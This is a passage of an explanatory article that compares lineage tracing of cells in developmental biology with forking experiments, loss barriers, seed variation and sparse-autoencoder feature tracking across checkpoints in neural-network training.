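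An exact replay also needs the optimizer state, the learning-rate schedule and any random choices made during training. Honarvar replayed the training of a transformer with 13,472 weights and reproduced every recorded loss and weight exactly, but doesn't promise identical results on different hardware. Different machines can add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. In the one-weight example with a curvature of 11, a rounding difference of 0.0000001 would grow to about 3 after 200 steps. In real networks the swings stay limited, but Cohen, Damian and colleagues still describe the motion at the edge of stability as highly sensitive to initial conditions.

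If replaying training from one saved checkpoint produces the same weights as the next, the replay has almost certainly recovered the missing steps. Otherwise, it is a different run from the same starting point, and a brief event in it may not have happened in the original.

Storage can also be a problem. At four bytes per weight, saving the weights at each of 1,000 steps takes about 280 gigabytes for the 70-million-weight Pythia model and 48 terabytes for the 12-billion-weight model. A researcher can save space by calculating a few measures during the replay and discarding the weights, but must decide beforehand what to measure.

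## What does lineage tracing show that snapshots cannot?

Biologists can't rerun an embryo's development from a saved state, but they can track a cell's descendants by giving it a mark that cells pass on when they divide. This method, called *lineage tracing*, gives evidence of ancestry that doesn't depend on how similar two cells' RNA is, so biologists can use it to test the assumptions behind pseudotime and optimal transport.

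### Marks that cells inherit

In the simplest version of lineage tracing, a virus inserts a random stretch of DNA, a *barcode*, into each cell's genome. The cell copies the barcode with the rest of its DNA whenever it divides, so all its descendants, together called a *clone*, carry it. The cell also copies the barcode into RNA, so a single sequencing run reads both the barcode and the cell's gene expression.

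Wagner and Klein (2020), in *Lineage tracing meets single-cell omics*, point out that every fork in a lineage tree built from barcodes is a cell division, whereas a fork on a map of cell states built from expression is only a hypothesis about where cells commit to different fates. The cells on its two branches may have committed long before the fork and merely looked alike until then.

Because sequencing kills marked cells too, biologists use a *sister-cell design*. They mark cells, let them divide at least once, sequence some members of each clone immediately and leave the rest to develop. The cells sequenced first stand in for the ancestors of the later ones. In the earlier example of two crossing cells, optimal transport wrongly paired 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. Barcodes would show the true pairing, because one barcode would appear at 0 on Monday and 3 on Tuesday, and the other at 2 on Monday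 and 1 on Tuesday.

### Blood cells in a dish

Weinreb, Rodriguez-Fraticelli and colleagues (2020) used this design in *Lineage tracing on transcriptional landscapes links state to fate during differentiation*. They barcoded blood progenitors from mouse bone marrow and let them divide in culture. They sequenced some of the cells on day 2 and others on days 4 and 6, by which time many had matured. In this experiment, they sequenced 130,887 cells and identified 5,864 clones. They also transplanted barcoded cells into mice and later recovered their descendants.

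The clones showed that monocytes, a type of white blood cell, form by two routes. Some monocytes shared barcodes mainly with neutrophils, another type of white blood cell, and others mainly with dendritic cells, which alert the immune system to invaders. The two kinds of monocyte also differed in gene expression, and each resembled the cells it shared barcodes with. A snapshot could have shown that monocytes vary, but not that the variation reflected different ancestry.

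The team then asked whether a progenitor's RNA contains everything that influences its fate. They separated sister cells into different wells, or different mice, and compared what the sisters became. Suppose half of all progenitors with a certain expression profile become monocytes and half become neutrophils. If each cell's fate is set at random after the separation, sisters will match 50% of the time. If instead each pair inherits a hidden bias that gives each sister a 90% chance of one particular fate, they will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. In the experiment, a sister's fate predicted a cell's fate better than the RNA measured on day 2 did. Signals from a shared well can't explain this, because the sisters grew separately.

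This is direct evidence of the hidden variables that are a concern in the theory of snapshots, but it doesn't show what they are. Wagner and Klein note that measurement noise or the way analysts process the counts can hide a property that a cell's RNA does reflect. Some of the missing information may therefore have been in the RNA that sequencing failed to capture.

The team also used the barcodes to test how well three programs that work from expression alone (population balance analysis, Waddington-OT and FateID) could predict the choice between monocytes and neutrophils. All three made useful predictions, but they detected the choice later than it appeared in the clones. Expression was a much better guide to a cell's progress than to its fate, since later members of a clone generally lay further along in pseudotime.

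### Barcodes that record a tree

A fixed barcode shows that two cells belong to the same clone, but not how closely they are related within it. Editable barcodes add this information. Biologists give an embryo's cells a row of artificial DNA sites and a gene-editing enzyme that occasionally makes a permanent change at one of them. Daughter cells inherit the changes made so far and acquire new ones. For example, suppose four cells end up with these edits:

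| Cell | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | a | b | none |
| **2** | a | b | c |
| **3** | a | none | d |
| **4** | none | e | none |

Cells 1, 2 and 3 share edit a, so they have a common ancestor that cell 4 doesn't share. Cells 1 and 2 also share edit b, so their lineages split last. If edits accumulate at a steady rate, the number of edits gives a rough date for each division.

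Even with a lineage tree, we don't know what the ancestral cells were like. Sequencing an embryo kills it, so each time point comes from a different embryo, in which barcode editing started afresh. Barcodes from one time point therefore can't be matched to those from another. The trees may also differ between embryos, because mammals, unlike some worms, don't develop through a fixed sequence of cell divisions.

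Forrow and Schiebinger (2021), in *LineageOT is a unified framework for lineage tracing and trajectory inference*, combine the lineage tree with optimal transport. LineageOT first uses each later cell's relatives to estimate what its ancestor looked like at the earlier time. It then matches these estimates to the cells measured at that time.

Suppose two of Tuesday's cells have expression levels of 8 and 0, and their last common ancestor lived on Sunday. LineageOT assumes that expression changes at random along the lineage tree. The first cell's Monday ancestor is one day away from that cell and three days from the other, counting back to Sunday and forward again. Weighting each cell by the inverse of its distance gives an estimate of ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 0 = 6 for the ancestor's expression. The same calculation gives 2 for the other cell's ancestor. LineageOT therefore matches the two cells to Monday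 cells near 6 and 2, whereas Waddington-OT would match them to Monday cells near 8 and 0.

Forrow and Schiebinger tested this on the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, whose cells divide in the same pattern in every individual, so biologists know the whole tree. On 5,123 cells with complete labels, LineageOT predicted both ancestors and descendants more accurately than Waddington-OT. The labels came partly from gene expression, which probably made the test harder for LineageOT because the tree could add less new information. But the team chose the noise setting that gave each program the smallest error, which requires knowing the answer.

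In their simulations, a lineage tree made little difference when one cell type split into two, but it greatly improved the inference of ancestors when two types converged on one. Sampling more often can fix some errors of optimal transport, but not its mistakes about converging cells, because cells from the two sources really do become alike.

LineageOT ignores the tree of the earlier sample. Lange, Piran and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping lineage-traced cells across time points with moslin*, use both trees by comparing pairs of cells. If two of Monday's cells are close relatives, the Tuesday cells matched to them should be close relatives too. Apart from a term that spreads out the coupling, moslin minimises

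(1 − α) Σ C<sub>ij</sub>P<sub>ij</sub> + α Σ (D<sub>ik</sub> − D′<sub>jl</sub>)² P<sub>ij</sub>P<sub>kl</sub>,

where P is the coupling and C<sub>ij</sub> is the difference in expression between Monday's cell i and Tuesday's cell j. D and D′ are the distances between relatives in Monday's and Tuesday's trees, and α sets how much the trees count. The trees alone can't settle the matter. If each sample contains two clones with identical trees, swapping them changes none of the distances, so only expression can show which Monday clone matches which Tuesday clone.

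In four simple simulations, moslin's average error was 10% lower than LineageOT's with the true lineage trees and 12% lower with trees reconstructed from barcodes. Reconstructed trees used without expression did worse than any other method tested. So far, lineage has worked better as a supplement to expression than as a replacement for it.

CoSpar, a program from 2022, works best on cultures in which the same clones appear at several times. It first allows moves only between members of the same clone, then repeatedly discards unlikely moves and averages the rest over cells with similar expression. It assumes that each cell has few possible destinations and that similar cells have similar fates. CoSpar can also run without barcodes, and on the blood data its predictions from RNA alone had a correlation of 0.69 with the early fate biases calculated from clones, close to the maximum of 0.72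 that held-out clones allowed. The score depended on how the analyst measured distance between cells, but it suggests that part of the delay in detecting fate choices came from the programs rather than the RNA. It doesn't explain why sister cells' fates agreed more than predicted from their RNA.

### Filling in the ancestors of a mouse embryo

The largest set of lineage trees so far comes from 16 mouse embryos, sampled every half-day from day 7.5 to day 10 of development. *Comprehensive Lineage Tracing Maps the Landscape of Cell Fate Decisions* reconstructed these trees and resolved about 75% of the cell divisions in that period. Gowri, Fishman and colleagues (2026) used the trees in *Learning developmental dynamics from lineage context* to train *lineage inpainting*, a method that fills in the gene expression of unmeasured ancestor cells.

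The method uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, with cells in place of words. The network receives a whole tree at once. The measured cells enter with their real expression, and the ancestors start as random noise. To update cell i, the network combines information from every other cell j with a weight proportional to

exp(q<sub>i</sub>·k<sub>j</sub>/√d + γD<sub>ij</sub>),

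where q<sub>i</sub> and k<sub>j</sub> are lists of d numbers that the network calculates from the two cells, and D<sub>ij</sub> is the length of the path between them in the tree. The network learns γ during training. In its early layers γ is strongly negative, so close relatives count most.

No one has measured the ancestors, so the network can't be trained on their true states. Gowri and colleagues compare populations instead. The day-8.5 ancestors that the network infers for a day-9.5 embryo should resemble, as a group, the cells measured in real day-8.5 embryos. Matching populations alone would not determine the dynamics, as with any set of marginals, so the training also compares pairs of sisters and whole paths between trees. A second network learns from the completed trees to generate ancestors or descendants for cells measured at a single time.

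In simulations with crossing trajectories, lineage inpainting recovered the true paths and methods based on optimal transport did not. One of these methods used the lineage tree in the same kind of formula as moslin, but its penalty on movement still led to the wrong pairing. The team also built 32 artificial family patterns from real cells, with two types of progenitor and four types of descendant chosen at random. These tests showed that, in place of least movement, lineage inpainting assumes that the average of a group of siblings lies closer to the right progenitor than to the wrong one. It recovered nearly every pattern that met this condition, and failed only among those that did not.

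Suppose two progenitors have expression levels of 0 and 10, on a scale that allows negative values. The first has descendants at −4 and 6, and the second has descendants at 4 and 14. Optimal transport assigns −4 and 4 to the first progenitor and 6 and 14 to the second, so it gets two of the four wrong. The sibling averages are 1 and 9, each closer to the correct progenitor. But if the first progenitor's descendants were at 9 and 11 and the second's at −1 and 1, each average would be closer to the wrong progenitor. Lineage inpainting compares families instead of single cells, but it still depends on resemblance.

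On the mouse data, 93% of the transitions the method inferred agreed with a list compiled by experts. It also beat two methods based on optimal transport on six measures, such as how rarely cells crossed between the embryo's basic tissue layers. None of the six measures compares an inferred ancestor with a real one. The method did no better than its competitors with only a few relatives, but outperformed them as the team supplied more.

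### Different ancestors, similar cells

Lineage inpainting and optimal transport disagreed most about endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, and several kinds of neuron. To find out why, Gowri and colleagues measured how much the inferred ancestors varied among each cell's 100 nearest neighbours in gene expression. The two methods tended to disagree more about cell types whose ancestors varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

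The ancestors of endothelial cells fell mainly into five types from different parts of the embryo. Because the model inferred these ancestors, the score alone could reflect the model's biases. The trees give firmer evidence because, on day 9.5, endothelial cells were spread across branches dominated by different non-endothelial tissues, as expected if they had separate origins. Earlier experiments had also found several origins for these cells. RNA velocity could not have distinguished these origins because, as Wagner and Klein explain, a cell's current direction of change doesn't reveal its origin once two lineages have converged.

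Converging cells may keep traces of where they came from. Gowri and colleagues took the genes that differed between the inferred source populations on day 8.5 and checked how many still differed between their descendants a day later. Endothelial cells had lost a much larger share of these differences than neurons. Hox genes, which mark position along the body, still differed in every case they examined.

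The team also used the model to predict the effect of losing Tbx5, a gene the heart and forelimbs need. They replaced each cell that expressed Tbx5 with the most similar cell that didn't, then let the model generate the replacement cells' descendants by the usual rules. The model predicted large changes where blood enters the heart and smaller changes where it leaves.

To test the prediction, they disrupted Tbx5 in eight embryos and sequenced about 90,000 cells on day 9.5, including 1,691 from the early heart. Across individual heart cells, the predicted and measured changes had a correlation of 0.57, so the prediction accounted for about a third of the variation. The model wrongly predicted a change in the canal between the heart's upper and lower chambers, and missed a delay in neuron development. This is a success for a model trained only on normal embryos, though earlier work had already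 found that the inflow end of the heart is affected most. The correlation also doesn't show how much the trees contributed.

### When a barcode misleads

Barcoding uses a sister cell sequenced early as a substitute for the ancestor of the later cells, so it is an imperfect standard for judging other methods, although researchers often treat it as the truth. If a cell divides into one daughter that is biased towards becoming a monocyte and another biased towards becoming a neutrophil, sequencing the first and following the second matches the first daughter's RNA to the second's fate. Such differences can make RNA look less informative than it is, but they can't have produced the agreement between separated sisters, because they would reduce it. Sibling training runs avoid this problem because they start from exact copies of one checkpoint, which researchers can still examine.

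Unrelated cells can also carry the same barcode. If 10,000 cells each receive one of a million equally common barcodes at random, about 1% of cells will share theirs with an unrelated cell. With 100,000 barcodes, almost 10% will. With editable barcodes, the same edit can occur independently in two branches. *Decoding cell fate* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2025) lists these repeated edits and undetected barcodes as causes of wrong trees. In a more detailed simulation by Lange and colleagues, moslin's advantage over LineageOT and CoSpar shrank as more of each barcode went undetected.

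Even when every barcode is correct, lineage tracing can miss some of a progenitor's possible fates because not every cell in a clone is sequenced. Suppose a clone contains ten monocytes and two neutrophils, and we sequence a fifth of the cells. There is a 0.8² = 64% chance of missing both neutrophils, and the progenitor will then seem to have had only one possible fate. In *Deciphering Cell Fate and Clonal Dynamics via Integrative Single-Cell Lineage Modeling*, Fu, Mathew and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this problem by grouping clones whose cells have similar expression patterns. In a simulation based on the 2020 blood data, their estimates of whether a cell had one or two possible fates correlated well with the truth (0.79 and 0.89), but less well for cells whose fate was still nearly undecided.

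Fast-dividing cells are also over-represented among clones seen at two times. Bonham-Carter and Schiebinger (2024), in *Cellular proliferation biases clonal lineage tracing and trajectory inference*, give an example with equal numbers of type A and type B cells, each with its own barcode. Each A cell leaves one descendant, each B cell leaves two, and the experimenter sequences half the cells each time. The chance of later sequencing at least one descendant of an early cell is 50% for A and 1 − 0.5² = 75% for B. Among the early cells with a known descendant, 40% are therefore A and 60% are B. In simulations, this bias could worsen CoSpar's fate predictions. It disappears if all cells grow at the same rate, and it doesn't affect clones seen at only one time.

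Cells in a dish receive a different mixture of signals than they would in the body, so a clone that made only monocytes in culture might have made neutrophils in bone marrow. Transplanted cells also face unusual conditions, because they have to rebuild part of a blood system. Editable barcodes in an embryo record what cells do in their normal surroundings, but not what the same cells could have done elsewhere.

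Even with these errors, it is safe to say that cells with similar expression can have different ancestors. A few wrong branches would not scatter endothelial cells among several tissues in embryo after embryo, and the trees were very similar across embryos. The evidence that fate can be biased before standard RNA sequencing detects it is also strong, at least in blood. Researchers do not yet know what carries that bias or exactly when a cell acquires it.

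Barcodes don't rule out aliasing either, because they don't record the path between two measurements. Wagner and Klein conclude that resolving such ambiguities would require following cell states over both short and long periods.

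## What do repeated runs from one checkpoint show?

Researchers can copy a checkpoint exactly, whereas biologists can't copy a cell and have to use sister cells instead. In a *forking experiment*, researchers copy a checkpoint, continue training the copies with one chosen factor changed, and compare the results. The continued copies are called *sibling runs*. The factor might be the training data, as in the Pythia team's test with feminine pronouns, the order of the data, or a small change to the weights. Researchers have mostly used these experiments to find out how much of a network's outcome is already settled at a given step.

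### The loss barrier

Equal loss doesn't mean that two siblings are alike, so researchers often compare them by blending their weights. If A and B are the two networks' lists of weights, αA + (1 − α)B is a point on the straight line between them. The *loss barrier* is the most by which the loss ℓ on this line exceeds the same blend of the two networks' own losses:

barrier = max<sub>0≤α≤1</sub> [ℓ(αA + (1 − α)B) − αℓ(A) − (1 − α)ℓ(B)].

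Suppose a network has a single weight x and its loss is (x² − 1)². The loss is 0 at x = 1 and x = −1 but 1 at the halfway point, x = 0, so the barrier between them is 1. Networks at 0.9 and 1.1 have no barrier between them because they lie in the same valley. Two networks with almost no barrier between them are *linearly connected*. An error barrier is defined the same way, using the percentage of wrong answers instead of the loss.

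### When copies stop separating

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues introduced this kind of fork in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They trained two copies of an image classifier from the same weights, but with different data orders and random image alterations. They counted the trained copies as connected if the error barrier between them was below 2 percentage points.

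When they forked at step 0, only the smallest network, which reads handwritten digits, passed this test. For the others, error along the line rose to the level of random guessing, although each copy was accurate on its own. Copies that forked later did stay connected:

| Network | Training images | Copies stay connected if forked after |
|---|---|---|
| **VGG-16** | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training |
| **ResNet-20** | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
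| **Inception-v3** | ImageNet, a much larger collection | 16% |
| **ResNet-50** | ImageNet | 20% |

A later fork also leaves the copies less time to separate. To rule out this explanation, the team repeated the experiment on the two CIFAR-10 networks, restarting the learning-rate schedule and training every copy for the full number of steps. The barriers did not change, so they depended on the state of the network at the fork.

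The percentages in the table come from new images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any fork the team tried. The difficulty of the images also matters. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) scored each training image by how far networks were from the right answer early in training, then measured the barrier between siblings separately on the 1,000 easiest and the 1,000 hardest images. As the fork moved later, the barrier soon fell close to zero on the easy images but lasted much longer on the hard ones. Training may therefore settle how a network handles easy images before it settles how the network handles hard ones.

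### A change to one weight

When siblings see different data, new noise pushes them apart at every step. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed this noise to measure how sensitive training itself is. Both copies saw the same batches in the same order, with the same image alterations, on hardware set to give repeatable results. Undisturbed, they finished identical. The team then disturbed one copy once, at a chosen step and by a chosen amount. The disturbance was either a rescaled gradient from one extra batch or random numbers distributed like the network's initial weights. They expressed its size as a percentage of the size of the initial weights.

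In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a disturbance of 0.01% at the start of training reliably produced a large barrier by the end. Even a tiny change to a single weight, well below the hardware noise that can prevent an exact replay, was enough.

The same disturbances had much less effect just 0.5% of the way through training, while the learning rate was still rising. By the halfway point, only a disturbance of 10% produced any barrier. Both kinds of disturbance caused high barriers at the start, but later the network withstood random disturbances better than those that followed a gradient.

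A wider, shallower network was more stable, as was one whose learning rate rose ten times more slowly. Combining both changes improved stability further but didn't remove the barrier for disturbances at the start. The effect of batch size is less clear because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other.

The paper takes its name from chaotic systems such as the weather, in which small differences grow exponentially. In a simplified model of training, the distance between the copies after t steps could grow as fast as

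‖ε‖ e<sup>λt</sup>,

where ‖ε‖ is the size of the disturbance and λ depends on the curvature of the loss. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially. Nor was the distance proportional to the size of the disturbance, as this formula would suggest. In one experiment, a disturbance a thousand times larger increased the final distance only from 39.4 to 40.4. We therefore can't work backwards from the distance between two finished networks to the size of whatever first separated them. Kwok and colleagues leave open what does determine how fast the copies separate.

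### When more pre-training lowers stability

The team also disturbed networks during fine-tuning, when a model that has learned one task trains on another. Longer pre-training made fine-tuning more stable in image classifiers that moved between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

Language models did not always follow this pattern. The team fine-tuned a BERT model from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps. On two of the five tasks, both about judging how two pieces of text are related, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. The team also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, which has about a billion weights, on mathematics problems from checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. Again, longer pre-training could make the model less stable.

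Kwok and colleagues suggest that the BERT model had overfitted its pre-training text, citing the last checkpoint's lower accuracy on the two tasks before fine-tuning. But at that stage all three checkpoints scored between 44% and 54% on tasks with two possible answers, which is close to guessing. The last checkpoint was also the most accurate after fine-tuning. The loss of stability is therefore better supported than overfitting as its explanation, although each fine-tuning result averages only two runs.

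### Same function, different weights

A barrier can separate two networks that behave identically. Suppose two networks each have two neurons and add the neurons' outputs. Each neuron outputs a weighted sum of two inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. In network A, neuron 1 uses only the first input and neuron 2 only the second, each with a weight of 1. In network B, the neurons are swapped. Given the inputs 1 and −1, both networks output 1. If we average their weights, each neuron gives both inputs a weight of one half, so both sums are zero and the averaged network outputs 0. Renumbering B's neurons makes it identical to A and removes the barrier.

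Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, applied this idea to VGG-16 classifiers trained from separate random starts. Reordering the neurons of one network reduced the error barrier from about 70% to between 3% and 8%. The order they found at the end of training also worked at earlier checkpoints. So most of the barrier between these runs came from how the neurons were numbered.

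However, Kwok and colleagues found that reordering did not lower the barrier for the disturbed copies of ResNet-20. They take this as a sign that the copies had learned different functions. The result doesn't prove this, because the search for the best order is approximate and may have missed one that works. Also, the evidence that reordering works comes mainly from wide networks.

Researchers can avoid the numbering problem by comparing activations. Kwok and colleagues gave both copies the same inputs and measured how similarly their last blocks arranged those inputs, using a score that ignores the order of the neurons. For the image classifiers trained from scratch, copies with less similar activations tended to have higher barriers. Even copies with no barrier had somewhat different activations, probably because connected networks can still treat individual examples differently.

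Distance between weights can be the most misleading measure. In the experiment where the final distance was about 39, the barrier was 0.00 to two decimal places. When the classifier moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 instead, the copies ended about 68 apart, but the barrier was still at most 0.01. Distance and barrier rose together in the ResNet-20 experiments but had little or no relationship in the fine-tuned BERT models. A claim that two runs "diverged" therefore means little unless the researcher specifies the measure.

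### Starting again from new seeds

Siblings share all training before the fork, so measuring how much early training varies requires complete reruns. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) analyzed ten runs of Pythia at each of five model sizes up to 410 million weights, combining the original runs with EleutherAI's reruns. Each seed changed both the initial weights and how documents were grouped into batches. The release also lists six extra runs of the 160-million-weight model, each changing only one of the two.

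Average accuracy was similar from seed to seed, but the models often disagreed on individual questions. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

and found that it settled at about 0.5. If two models would agree on 25% of questions by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5%. Agreement had been higher, about 0.7, around step 1,000. The team suspects that this was because all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers, so high agreement early in training isn't necessarily a sign of shared learning.

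Two of the ten models of the largest size were outliers, with spikes in their loss and sudden drops in accuracy. Someone who trained only one model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier. Van der Wal and colleagues also used a hidden Markov model to divide the runs into states, and the two outliers left the usual path through these states long before their accuracy fell. But the states predicted final accuracy reliably only when the team used at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, which is too late to save much computation.

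Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of the variation between independent runs survives in siblings. They forked small language models at four points and gave the copies the remaining data in different orders. They defined disagreement as the amount by which pooling the models' predictions lowers the loss. If b is the amount of training before the fork and T the total, the share of disagreement lost, compared with independent runs, is roughly

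0.857 (b/T)<sup>0.445</sup>.

| Fork after | 0.5% of training | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disagreement lost** | 8% | 31% | 63% | 82% |

The last figure is an extrapolation, since the latest fork was 62.5% of the way through training. In the formula, disagreement decreases gradually as the fork moves later, with no threshold like the ones Frankle and colleagues found. The two results don't contradict each other, because linearly connected networks can still make different predictions. The studies also used different kinds of network.

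A small spread among siblings can therefore make a result look more reliable than it is. *Forking* (2026), a study of sudden overfitting, continued training one language model three times with the same data order. The gap it measured at the end of training had a standard deviation of at most 0.015. The paper notes that this figure covers only variation in continued training, and three models trained from scratch might have differed by much more.

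Disagreement between independent runs also shrinks as models grow, but slowly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' fit for Pythia implies that a model ten times larger has about 27% less disagreement, so large models are still likely to vary between seeds.

### Copies and sister cells

None of these studies compares its copies with sister cells, but the two designs are similar enough to set side by side:

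| | Sister cells | Copies of a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| **Starting state** | Similar, but division may share out the contents unevenly | Identical in everything the checkpoint records |
| **Measuring that state** | Sequencing a sister destroys it, and the other may already differ | Researchers can examine the checkpoint at any time |
| **Later noise** | Experimenters can't make it the same for both | Researchers can make it the same or different |
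| **Time of the fork** | When a cell divides | Any saved step |
| **Number** | Two per division | As many as the budget allows |

Because of these differences, agreement between siblings means something different in each case. Separated sister cells shared a fate more often than their RNA predicted, which showed biologists that the cells had inherited something the RNA measurements missed. When copies of a checkpoint agree despite different data orders, researchers already have all the weights the copies inherited but don't know which of them matter.

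If the checkpoint doesn't include the optimizer state, both copies restart with an empty optimizer, which may change how they train. They can still be compared with each other, but the original run is no longer a fair control because its optimizer was never reset.

### What a fork shows about causes

If two copies differ in only one factor, that factor caused any later difference between them. But early in training, almost any change makes the copies diverge. Suppose we remove computer code from the data of one copy, and it scores 65% on a reasoning test while the unchanged copy scores 62%. If five more copies, each with only one weight slightly altered, score between 58% and 66%, the 3-point gap is no evidence that removing code helps. Researchers who fork a run early in training therefore need to compare several copies that have the change with several that have irrelevant changes.

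The result also applies only to that checkpoint and to training from then on. If removing code at step 100,000 has no effect, code may still have been essential at step 5,000. Runs forked from one of the outlying Pythia runs might also respond differently from runs forked from a typical one. To make a general claim, researchers would have to fork several independent runs.

Forking a run at several steps can narrow down when an outcome became settled. If copies made at step 1,000 end up with different solutions and copies made at step 2,000 end up with the same one, the outcome was settled between those steps, but the comparison doesn't identify which change in the weights settled it. The result also applies only to the kind of noise the researchers used, because Kwok and colleagues found that stronger disturbances could still separate copies that ordinary noise no longer separated. To test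 whether a particular component was responsible, researchers would have to alter it in one copy and make an equally large change elsewhere in another.

### The price of a fork

Ten complete runs take ten times as much computation as one. Ten sibling runs that fork halfway through training take 5.5 times as much, or 5 times if the checkpoint already exists, but by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' formula they lose 63% of the disagreement between runs. Forking later saves more computation but reveals less about how training might have gone.

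For large models, even a few complete reruns may be impractical. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because larger models required too much computation. On the same data, one run of the 12-billion-weight Pythia model takes about 29 times as much computation as a run of the 410-million-weight model. Short forks that continue ten copies of a Pythia checkpoint for 1,000 steps each take about 7% of the computation of one full run. They are long enough to test for an immediate effect, but not for one that appears 50,000 steps later.

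## Can a learned feature be followed across checkpoints?

Features, unlike neurons and attention heads, have no fixed numbers that identify them from one checkpoint to the next. To find out when a network began to recognise plural nouns, researchers have to find its features at several checkpoints, then decide which of them count as the same feature.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, h. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds this list in two steps:

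z = σ(W<sub>enc</sub>h + b<sub>enc</sub>),  ĥ = W<sub>dec</sub>z + b<sub>dec</sub>.

The list z has one entry per feature, and there are usually many more features than numbers in h. The function σ sets most entries to zero. In a *top-k* autoencoder, for example, it keeps only the k largest. Each column of W<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is its strength on this token. If a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has strength 5 and all the others are zero, the rebuilt activation is (3, 4) plus the constant b<sub>dec</sub>. Training adjusts the matrices to bring ĥ close to h.

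This procedure does not fix the order of the features. If we swap features 40 and 41 in both matrices and in b<sub>enc</sub>, every output stays the same, so the features are numbered independently in each new autoencoder.

### Matching features afterwards

One solution is to train the autoencoders separately and match their features later. Researchers run the same text through both checkpoints, record how strongly each feature responds to each token, and calculate the correlation between every earlier feature and every later one. The *Hungarian algorithm* then finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation. Suppose three features at step 1,000 (A, B and C) have these correlations with three features at step 10,000 (X, Y and Z):

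| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| **B** | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| **C** | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

A's best match is X, but if they are paired, the highest possible total is 1.90, with B–Y and C–Z as the other pairs. Pairing A with Y and B with X raises the total to 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.70 = 2.35, so the algorithm pairs A with Y instead.

The matching rule can change a feature's apparent history. If we accept only correlations of at least 0.5, the best assignment shows all three features surviving, but pairing A with X first makes B seem to die and Y seem new. A one-to-one rule also can't represent a split. If A divided into X and Y, we would record one survivor and one birth.

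In practice, the two matching rules usually agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders trained on one network and found almost the same share of matched features with the Hungarian algorithm as with each feature's best match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the two rules selected nearly identical sets of features.

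### Fifty persistent features

The most detailed study to use matching is *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026). The team used seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000) of the Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights. At each checkpoint, they trained a separate top-k autoencoder on each of four layers. They counted a feature as active if it responded to at least 0.5% of 20,000 test tokens, and matched features one to one between successive checkpoints, with a minimum correlation of 0.5. An active feature with no earlier match was "born", one with no later match "died", and a matched feature was "stable".

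They defined *persistent carriers* as features that were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Of the 51 carriers in the smaller model, 37 were already present at step 1,000, as were 29 of the 49 in the larger model. With stricter definitions, the smaller model's share rose from 73% to 86% and then 100%. The team takes this as stronger evidence of an early start, but the strictest definition requires a feature to be stable at all six checkpoints, including step 1,000, so the 100% follows from the definition.

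The number of carriers is also hard to reconcile with another result. In the smaller model, 43% of the quarter of features with the most varied firing at step 1,000 survived to the end. That would be more than 300 features, all of which should count as carriers under the stated definition. Further criteria in an appendix, including that carriers must have broad firing patterns, may explain the difference.

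To test whether the carriers mattered, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once and measured how much the model's loss rose. They compared this with removing similar numbers of two other kinds of feature. *Roots* have firing patterns that contain those of at least ten other features, and *leaves* contain none. The brackets give 95% intervals:

| Features removed | Rise in loss, 160M model | Rise in loss, 410M model |
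|---|---|---|
| **Persistent carriers** | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| **Roots that did not persist** | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| **Leaves** | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, the intervals for carriers and other roots overlap, so the extra harm from removing persistent features is uncertain. In the larger model, carriers clearly mattered more than either comparison group. Leaves also mattered more than non-persistent roots in that model, so firing broadly was not enough to make a feature important.

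Nearly all the increase in loss in the smaller model came from removing 19 carriers with no clear meaning, many of which respond to broken characters or fragments of text. Removing only these raised the loss by 0.91 (0.06 to 2.55), while removing only the 32 that people could interpret raised it by 0.001 (−0.31 to 0.17).

The team also tried to predict the carriers from firing patterns at step 1,000. Given one future carrier and one other feature, their predictor ranked the carrier higher about 80% of the time in the smaller model and 83% in the larger. Carriers were still hard to find because they are rare. Of the 3,198 features ranked in the smaller model, only four of the top 37 became carriers, though a random 37 would usually have contained none.

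### One dictionary for every checkpoint

A *crosscoder* avoids matching by learning one set of features, or dictionary, for all the checkpoints together. If a<sup>t</sup>(x) is the activation that checkpoint t produces for token x, then

f(x) = σ(Σ<sub>t</sub> W<sub>enc</sub><sup>t</sup>a<sup>t</sup>(x) + b<sub>enc</sub>),  â<sup>t</sup>(x) = W<sub>dec</sub><sup>t</sup>f(x) + b<sub>dec</sub><sup>t</sup>.

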